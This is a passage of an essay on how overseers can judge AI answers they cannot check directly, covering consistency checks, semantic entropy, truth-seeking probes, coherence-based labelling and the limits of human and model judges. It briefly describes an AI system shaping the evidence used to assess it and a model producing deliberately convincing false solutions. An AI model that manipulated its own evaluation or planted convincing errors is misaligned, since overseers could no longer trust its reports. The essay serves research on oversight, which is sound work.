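Epidemiologists can examine the data behind a claim, whereas an overseer often has only an AI system's answer and that system's own justification. Varying the inputs can make up for some of the missing data, as the X-ray study shows, but the researchers in that study also had the images, the patients' records and the freedom to train new models. A hospital that buys access to a commercial system may have none of these.

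Many AI claims are also not about causes. "This X-ray comes from a Black patient" and "this mole is cancerous" involve no dose, and it makes no sense to ask what mechanism makes them true. The overseer can still check such claims for consistency and coherence, and can use negative controls in the looser sense of cases where the right answer is "no". The other criteria on Hill's list apply only if the overseer asks instead what causes the system's output.

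Outcomes may come late or never. If a bank follows an AI recommendation to reject a mortgage applicant, nobody finds out whether that applicant would have repaid. The bank can identify false acceptances from defaults, but it can't identify false rejections, however long it keeps records. Lung cancer took decades to appear, but doctors recorded cases in both smokers and non-smokers.

Cigarettes also changed slowly enough for a long study to follow roughly the same product throughout, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Tempest-Walters replies that his records describe features of the answers, so they remain useful when the model changes. This works for an illegal chess move, which is wrong whichever model proposes it. It is less convincing for a feature such as a detailed justification, which might be a good sign from one model and mean very little from another.

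Finally, an AI system, unlike tobacco, can influence the evidence used to assess it. It may select the studies it cites, decide which analysis to run and write the justification that another model will rate. Its training may also have favoured answers that score well on such ratings. The overseer can at least take over some of these choices by picking the new data and the negative controls independently, without revealing which cases are controls.

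## Does consistency show that an AI's answers are true?

Suppose a hospital asks its AI system five times whether ceftriaxone and lansoprazole are dangerous together. If four answers are "dangerous" and one is "safe", the overseer knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing any pharmacology. If all five are "dangerous", they could all be right or all be wrong. Consistency is therefore at most evidence of truth, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the answers came from.

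### When agreement counts as evidence

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which consistency is good evidence of truth. Several witnesses, none of them very reliable, tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false, so it can make the story highly probable even though no single witness could. This works only if the witnesses are independent and each is at least somewhat more likely to report something true than something false.

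The same reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose a question has n possible answers, two independent sources are each right with probability p, and their errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Both are right with probability p², and both give the same wrong answer with probability (1 − p)²/(n − 1). If they agree, the chance that they are right is

p² / [p² + (1 − p)²/(n − 1)]

With ten possible answers and sources that are right 70% of the time, this is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.01), or 98%. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

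| Two sources that agree | Chance that their answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time, ten possible answers | 98% |
| The same, but only two possible answers | 84% |
| Ten possible answers, but the second source copies the first half of the time | 79% |
| The second source always copies the first | 70% |
| Independent, ten possible answers, but each right only 10% of the time | 10% |

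The drug question has only two answers, so the second row is the best an overseer could get. The same figure applies to a question with many possible answers if everyone who gets it wrong has the same misconception. The sources in the last row are only guessing, so their agreement adds no evidence. Asking one model the same question twice is close to the fourth row. Two models trained on similar data fall somewhere in between, but an overseer will rarely know where.

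Agreement on a single answer is the simplest kind of coherence. Philosophers have also tried to measure how well different claims fit together, hoping that a higher score would mean the claims were more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (*Bayesian Epistemology*, 2003) and Erik Olsson (*Against Coherence*, 2005) proved under slightly different assumptions that no such measure works in general, even when the sources are independent and somewhat reliable.

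In an example along the lines of Bovens and Hartmann's argument, three independent sources each report a different claim, and there is a 10% chance beforehand that all three claims are true. In set A, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false. In set B, there is a 30% chance that exactly one is false and a 60% chance that all three are. If the sources report false claims a fifth as often as true ones, set A is 74% likely to be entirely true after the reports and set B 61%. If they report false claims four-fifths as often as true ones, the figures are 14.8% for A and 15.5% for B, so the order reverses. A score that depends only on how the claims fit together would rank the sets the same way in both cases. An overseer therefore needs some separate idea of how reliable the sources are to learn much from coherence.

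### Testing software without knowing the right answer

Programmers have long used inconsistency to find errors. Someone testing a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 37 degrees, but does know that it equals the sine of 143 degrees. If the program gives different results for the two angles, it has a bug. This is *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether a relation that must hold between correct outputs also holds between a program's actual outputs. The name dates from a 1998 technical report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues in Hong Kong. A program that returns zero for every angle would pass this test, so a pass is much less informative than a failure.

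Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and a human cannot say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct. But anyone who knows the rules can see that some pairs of positions should get the same rating. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change either player's chances of winning.

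| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

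Each disagreement puts a lower limit on the error. If the engine rates two equivalent positions 0.5 apart, at least one rating must be off by 0.25 or more. Consistency checks can't set an upper limit, because two identical ratings can both be off by any amount.

Large failures were rare, but some would have mattered in play. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but it put Black's chance at 0% after that move. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many large failures. An algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many. An overseer who tries a few cases and finds no inconsistency has therefore learned little about the worst failures.

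The chess results also give reason not to read too much into inconsistency. Leela gives contradictory ratings in thousands of positions and still beats every human. Fluri and colleagues found similar failures in Stockfish, another superhuman engine, and concluded that consistency is not necessarily correlated with the usual measures of playing strength. A contradiction shows that a particular rating is wrong, but it is a poor reason to prefer a human's judgement about the next move to the engine's.

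They also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two language models that are now long out of date, using groups of related questions whose answers should be consistent. For example, the probability that women will hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they won't should add up to 100%, and the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres should never get slower from one year to the next. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of the negated pairs, 12.5% of the paraphrased questions and 16% of the questions about quantities that can move in only one direction. It also had strong violations on 59% of the tests of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations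 in the paraphrasing test.

GPT-3.5-turbo also made bail decisions about 1,560 real suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. These cases fail a dose-response test, so at least one decision in each pair was wrong, even though lawyers might disagree about which.

### Do more consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

A forecast for 2035 is an extreme case of a claim that an overseer cannot check in time. Anyone can measure its consistency with other forecasts today, so it would help if consistency predicted accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using questions whose answers were already known but had been settled after the models' training data ended.

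They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning an election that one of them must win. If the forecaster treats these probabilities as prices, a trader can sell a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out only $1 whoever wins. The actual measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader buys and sells. If a is the probability given to an event and b the probability given to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

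−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

This measure is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, the threshold the researchers used for failing a check. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.06, although that pair's total is also 10 points away from 100%. The measure gives more weight to errors near certainty, which makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to most decisions than that between 50% and 60%.

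Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight language models. They compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What should hold | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
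|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

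The simple checks were unreliable, perhaps because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. A check that an ignorant forecaster fails is more likely to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

Still, an overseer should be careful with the 0.92. There were few forecasters, and the conditional check was the best of ten, so its high correlation may be partly luck, although it did well on both sets of questions. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Their error rate on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks together. Because these correlations compare whole forecasters,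 they may help an overseer decide which system to buy, but they don't show whether a particular forecast is right.

The team tested whether making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. For each question, their program generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts, and adjusted them until the trader could make no profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations fell from 11% to 3% on negated pairs but rose from 12.5% to 17% on paraphrases.

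We would expect this if consistency mainly results from knowledge. A forecaster who understands the world well will give consistent probabilities without trying to. Averaging two contradictory forecasts removes the contradiction but adds no information about what will happen.

### Answers that change when the question is repeated

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this variation into a warning sign. Their method collects several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

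entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a split of eight to two gives 0.5, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.3. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this entropy predicted errors better than the probabilities a model assigns to individual words, and it needs no retraining, so a hospital could use it as a safety gate.

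The method targets *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that a model produces more or less arbitrarily. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that these occur when a model answers without the necessary knowledge, which training tends to reward. Such answers vary because nothing in the model favours one over another. But a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this objection to all methods that check a model against itself, because such methods measure the model's internal state and have no outside standard of truth.

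A hypothetical example shows how much this limits the overseer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, 15 wrong through confabulation and 15 wrong because of errors it learned in training. The overseer accepts only answers with low entropy, which lets through 65 of the right answers, 2 confabulations and all 15 learned errors. Of the accepted answers, 65 out of 82 are right, or 79%, up from 70% before the check. Right answers are about 1.6 times as likely to pass as wrong ones (the check's likelihood ratio). Even if the check caught every confabulation, the share would rise only to 81%. Asking each question a thousand times would not raise it further, because the model would keep repeating its learned errors.

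If all 30 errors had been confabulations, the same check would have let through 4 of them, and 94% of the accepted answers would have been right. So semantic entropy may work very well on obscure facts that rarely appear in a model's training material, and badly on questions where that material is consistently wrong. Medicine has many questions of the second kind. For example, a model trained only on textbooks from the 1990s would probably state every time that hormone therapy protects the heart.

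### Searching inside a model for consistent beliefs

The checks so far use a model's answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked instead at its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. They hoped to find what a model represents as true, even when its answers are false, without using examples labeled as correct or incorrect. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

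Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations for each text and gives a probability that the text is true. If the probe gives p⁺ to the "yes" version and p⁻ to the "no" version, the training tries to minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

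The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0, which prevents the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. The most promising result came from a test in which the prompt began with wrong answers. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the CCS probes stayed above 82%. The probes seemed to be detecting something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

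Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logical argument for the method fails. A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question about animals, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question. Both terms of the formula would then be zero, so the probe would get a perfect score, although it has nothing to do with truth. A probe based on any other division of the questions into two groups would score just as well, so negation consistency cannot single out truth.

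The proof shows that bad probes can score perfectly, but not that training will produce them. That depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. To test this, the researchers gave film reviews to the model Chinchilla to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. CCS did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many runs, which differed only in their random starting point, it separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

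In a second, more realistic experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Keeping track of what different people believe would help a language model predict what they will write. The beliefs of a character or a political movement can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency conditions may not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes in this experiment may have detected something simpler, such as whether Alice's word matched the final word of the prompt.

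Evidence also suggests that consistency was not what made CCS work. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and ignores consistency. In the original experiments it was about 97% as effective as CCS, and its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than the predictions of two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Both techniques seem to have succeeded mainly because they compared the "yes" and "no" versions of each question, which let them find truth when it was the most prominent difference between the two.

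Later work has not shown that the original argument holds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to keep distracting features from dominating the search, but acknowledges that the feature that then stands out may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS probes trained on nine datasets with 30 random starting points did not reliably reach good accuracy on all nine.

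### Training a model on its own coherent answers

A more recent method has been far more successful. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which labels a set of examples without human help and then trains a model on those labels. Its score for a set of labels is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

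where α sets the balance between the two parts. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. Suppose the examples are solutions to maths problems, each labelled "true" or "false". If the labels follow correctness, a model that knows some maths can work out the pattern and predict the next label with confidence. If they are random, it can't. A contradiction is a pair of labels that cannot both hold, such as "true" for two different answers to one problem.

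The procedure usually starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It picks another example, has the model predict its label from the examples already labelled, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search does not get stuck early. It can also change earlier labels.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy of CCS |
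|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

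The last task is especially relevant to overseers because human annotators got only 60% right, so training on their labels would have taught the model their mistakes. The researchers at first suspected that correct labels had leaked into the procedure, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels. One of them also reproduced the results with separate code. They then used the method to help train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with commercial-quality human labels, though it did worse on maths and coding.

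Coherence made the labels more useful than their accuracy alone would explain. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the ICM labels, and models learned less from these than from the ICM labels. But formal logic mattered less than the method's name might suggest. Removing the rule against contradictions made the results only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions. The rule was essential in the task of choosing between replies, though, because without it the procedure nearly always gave every example the same label.

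ICM does not refute the impossibility proofs, which concern coherence alone, because it measures coherence with the probabilities of a model that has already learned a great deal about the world. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, which defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In their example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. A person has a 30% chance of choosing mayonnaise for both, and a 17.5% chance of choosing each of four other combinations, such as mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries. Mustard is the most popular sauce for burgers (35%, tied with "other"), but mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair of answers because it is the most probable pair.

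The example also shows that the information comes from the model's starting probabilities, since different ones would make another pair of sauces the most coherent. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this general type, the best guaranteed minimum accuracy comes from starting with the model whose probabilities are closest to those that produced the data. They add that the best guarantee may not bring the best results in practice. This dependence on the starting model resembles Lewis's condition that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Coherence can combine many weak signals in a model into a strong one, but if the model has no signal about a subject, or a wrong one, coherence can't supply the right one.

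Wen and colleagues built a task to show this. They generated pairs of poems and counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. A model cannot guess such a private preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the method to opinion surveys. On one set of questions, answers were predicted with 71.7% accuracy using labels from ICM and 71.2% using labels from the real surveys. On another, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. The method clearly helped for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. These results are impressive for predicting opinions, but they should make an overseer more cautious about treating consistency as evidence of truth. The same procedure that finds correct solutions to maths problems also finds what people in a given country tend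 to think, whether or not they are right, because it finds the pattern that the model associates with the task.

Pushing for more coherence can also do harm. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly had a small model replace its answers to 100 maths problems with ones that fitted better with the rest. In their best setting, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. But in early attempts, the process sometimes settled on highly coherent answers that were mostly wrong, until they mixed in the model's original judgement. In the final version, the best round of each run averaged 46%, well above where the runs ended. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the best of 40 rounds favours lucky ones, and someone without the correct answers cannot tell which round was best.

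### A test that found deliberate errors

One experiment by the same team is closer to an overseer's situation because the judge was much weaker than the system it judged. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems and, at the researchers' request, "incorrect but convincing" ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, too small to follow the mathematics, then scored both kinds.

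When the small model scored the solutions one by one, it gave higher scores to the false ones. The researchers then measured how much more probable the solutions in each group were together than separately, and the honest solutions scored higher. This may be because correct solutions to related problems rely on the same facts and methods, while each false solution needs its own invented step.

This result is one of the best reasons to take coherence seriously, since it may be easy to make one false claim convincing but harder to keep a whole set of them consistent. But it is preliminary. The prompt called for errors that would convince a reader and didn't require them to be consistent with one another, so the experiment does not show what a system trained to pass this check would do.

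### When another pattern is more prominent than truth

The tasks on which ICM did well had some convenient features. Nothing in the maths problems competed with correctness as a way to sort the answers, there were similar numbers of true and false examples, and every question had an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these features one at a time. They tested CCS and several other methods, including some that learn from easier problems with known answers. In place of ICM, they used a procedure that labels examples over several rounds and needs less compute. Earlier work had found it about as accurate. They did not test the version in which the model is retrained on the labels, so their results may not fully apply to ICM at its best.

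First, they added distractions to pairs of maths solutions. When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The drop was larger for features that were more salient to the model.

The next experiment used real political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. The labels were still coherent, so an overseer who checked only their consistency would have had no reason to object.

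Most methods also did poorly when one kind of example was rare. The researchers tried to separate malicious computer commands from harmless ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were harmless, as they probably would be in real use. Only one method, which had learned from a separate set of easy examples, achieved an AUC above 0.75, and it did well (0.87) only with the larger of two models. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgements as to the maths.

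Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. Methods like these are most useful where there are no correct answers to check against, such as when testing whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways people would miss. Without those answers, a method that has found the wrong pattern looks the same as one that has found the right one.

An overseer can get some protection by deliberately adding distractions, as Farquhar and colleagues did with "Banana" and "Shed". These distractions serve as negative controls, so the overseer should reject the method if its labels follow them. If the method passes this test, its labels may still follow something that nobody thought to add, as they followed political leaning in the fact-checking task.

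## How well do people and models judge what is plausible?

Coherence and mechanism checks need a judge, which may be a doctor, a journal's reviewers or another AI model. Judges make mistakes, and researchers have measured how often for several kinds of judge.

### Telling real results from altered ones

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing an increase to a decrease. The altered version had to stay coherent, so that nobody could spot it by looking for a contradiction. Test-takers had to pick the real abstract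 from each pair.

The 171 neuroscientists who took the test were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose only to 66.2% when counting just the fifth of answers to each question from people who rated their own expertise highest. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the human average.

The researchers did not ask the models for an opinion. They measured each version's *perplexity*, which is how surprising a model finds a text, and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. If the model gives each successive word a probability p before seeing it, then

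perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. The model relies only on what usually follows what in scientific writing, so BrainBench is a very pure measure of plausibility.

The models do not seem to have succeeded by memorising the abstracts. The standard test for memorised text found no sign of it, and a small model that the team trained from scratch, on literature without the test items, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods too, not just picking up on any slightly unnatural wording.

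*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners that do not need language in its human form. This makes it harder to say what the models had learned. An overseer who uses such a model as a judge therefore gets a second opaque claim, about whether the first one is plausible, although the second at least has a measured error rate.

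The models and the neuroscientists tended to make different mistakes. How hard a question was for a model had a correlation of only 0.15 with how hard it was for people, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. A second model would therefore add much less than you would expect from its accuracy, while a person could add something despite being less accurate. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, where teams of people and models did better than either alone.

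People and models were also both more accurate on BrainBench when they were more confident, so an overseer could act only on the confident verdicts. This may not hold on other tests. *SciPredict AI Research Scientist* reports that models predicted experimental outcomes correctly 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%, and it found fundamental limits on telling which predictions to trust. The two tests' scores are not comparable, because guessing would give 50% on BrainBench, but they suggest that recognising the right result beside a wrong one is much easier than predicting it.

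Most overseers have a harder task because they see only one version of a claim. An AI system that warns about two drugs, for example, doesn't supply a second version of the warning with the opposite conclusion. A hospital that rents a commercial model may also be unable to compute perplexity, and Luo and colleagues found that models tuned for conversation did worse than the original versions.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

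BrainBench counts the published result as correct, although some published results are wrong, so a judge could score well by knowing what neuroscientists tend to report. Replication projects give a better standard because researchers repeat a study, usually with more participants, and check whether they get the same result.

Several projects asked other researchers to predict whether findings would replicate. In some of them, the forecasters traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, and the final price served as the group's estimate of the probability that it would. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects in the social sciences, covering 103 findings, about half of which replicated. The markets' predictions were correct 73% of the time.

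These forecasters could see the original statistics as well as the claim, so their success does not come from plausibility alone. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without training in social science short descriptions of 27 studies. People who saw only the descriptions correctly predicted whether a study would replicate 59% of the time, and people who were also told how strong the original evidence was did so 67% of the time.

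A more recent test came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to find quicker ways of assessing research claims. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2024) had groups discuss and rate claims from the first months of the pandemic, and then ran 29 replications. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%. That is too few replications to show that beginners are better judges, but as on BrainBench, expertise made less difference than one might expect.

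The table converts these scores into likelihood ratios, assuming each judge is equally likely to err in either direction. The last column shows how much a favourable verdict would raise belief in a claim that started with a 10% chance of being true.

| Judge and task | Right | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, replications, description only | 59% | 1.4 | 14% |
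| Neuroscientists, BrainBench | 63% | 1.7 | 16% |
| Laypeople, replications, told the strength of the evidence | 67% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Prediction markets, replications | 73% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Language models, BrainBench | 81% | 4.4 | 33% |

None of these would be enough to make an unlikely claim probable. The assumption about errors also somewhat favors the markets, because forecasters in these projects usually expected more findings to replicate than actually did. Saying "yes" too easily makes a judge's "yes" less informative and their "no" more informative.

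### Judging research proposals

For some claims, nobody can check a judgement of plausibility against an outcome, at least not soon. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton studied one such claim, that a proposed piece of AI safety research is worth doing, to find out whether models could take over some of this judging from people. Anthropic, where two of the three work, says that for tasks this hard to verify there is no alternative to treating human judgement as the ground truth.

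The human judgements were an unreliable standard. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgements that they held with strong confidence.

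For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. This estimate covers only the clearest cases, and it is weak evidence of whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

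The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than chance, although several, including Claude Opus 5, were released after Fable 5. Fable 5's score may be partly luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would be expected to get about 60% right. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score one proposal at a time, which would be a surprising coincidence if it were only guessing.

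Two of the models' errors would matter whenever a model is used as a judge. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, although order should have no effect. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on pairs with the same prompt rose by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

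A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used little text for their reasoning and could not search the web. This seems a fair criticism of the 77% and 60% figures, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who may have to judge many AI outputs a day in similar conditions.

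A low score could also mean that the experts share a mistaken taste and the model does not. We cannot tell from the test whether this is the case, because it includes no research outcomes to compare the labels with.

### Judges who have already seen the answer

The neuroscientists in BrainBench did not know which abstract a model preferred, but an overseer usually sees the AI system's answer before forming a judgement, and often has good reason to think the system knows more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how these conditions affect people's judgement.

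In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, before and after talking to a version of GPT-4. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the people first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it brought no overall advantage. Such an advantage is hard to get because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on the questions it got right cancels a gain of three points on the others.

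The second study gave people long answers from the model and let them check the claims online. One group also received advice from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. People who look mainly for pages that support what they have just read will usually find some. They may feel that they have been careful, but false claims pass this kind of check nearly as easily as true ones.

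Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more hopeful experiment from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone, apparently by questioning it closely. But on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success could have come from a simpler strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things each year.

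The model in these studies is now very old. A better model would be right more often, so accepting its answers would work better on average. But participants also tended to find support for an answer they had already seen. That is a human tendency, so there is no reason to expect less of it with a newer model.

### Explaining a finding and its opposite

The mechanism check is useful only if credible mechanisms are harder to find for false claims than for true ones. Several experiments suggest that people find them about equally easily for both.

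In a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a large survey of US troops in the Second World War, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld illustrated how a finding and its opposite can both seem obvious. He listed several supposed findings, each with a short explanation. For example, soldiers from the countryside were in better spirits than soldiers from cities because they were used to hardship, and Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the Pacific islands because they were used to hot weather. Readers might have thought these results too obvious to need a survey. Lazarsfeld then revealed that the survey had found the opposite in every case, and remarked that readers would have called the actual results obvious as well.

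Explaining a claim can also make people believe it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave participants two invented case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Some participants read that the successful firefighter liked taking risks, and others read that he was cautious. Participants had little trouble explaining either pattern. They went on believing in the relationship they had read about even after the experimenters told them that the cases were fictitious, which left them with no evidence for it. Those who had written an explanation held on to the belief more firmly.

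In *Effects of Explanation and Counterexplanation on the Development and Use of Social Theories* (1986), Anderson and Sechler showed that, even without the invented cases, participants who explained why a relationship might hold came to think it more likely. The effect largely disappeared when they also explained why the opposite might hold.

An overseer can therefore easily test the mechanism check before relying on it. Before asking how ceftriaxone and lansoprazole could disturb the heart together, the overseer can ask a pharmacologist, or a model, to explain why the combination would be harmless or even protective. If that explanation comes just as easily, being able to explain the danger is little evidence that it is real (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). For example, biologists found mechanisms for both protection and harm from beta-carotene.

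A tested mechanism is much better evidence than an imagined one, because the test could have counted against it. The Columbia team might have found no blocked channel in its cells, and it found no significant effect with cefuroxime.

### A refutation of a standard assumption

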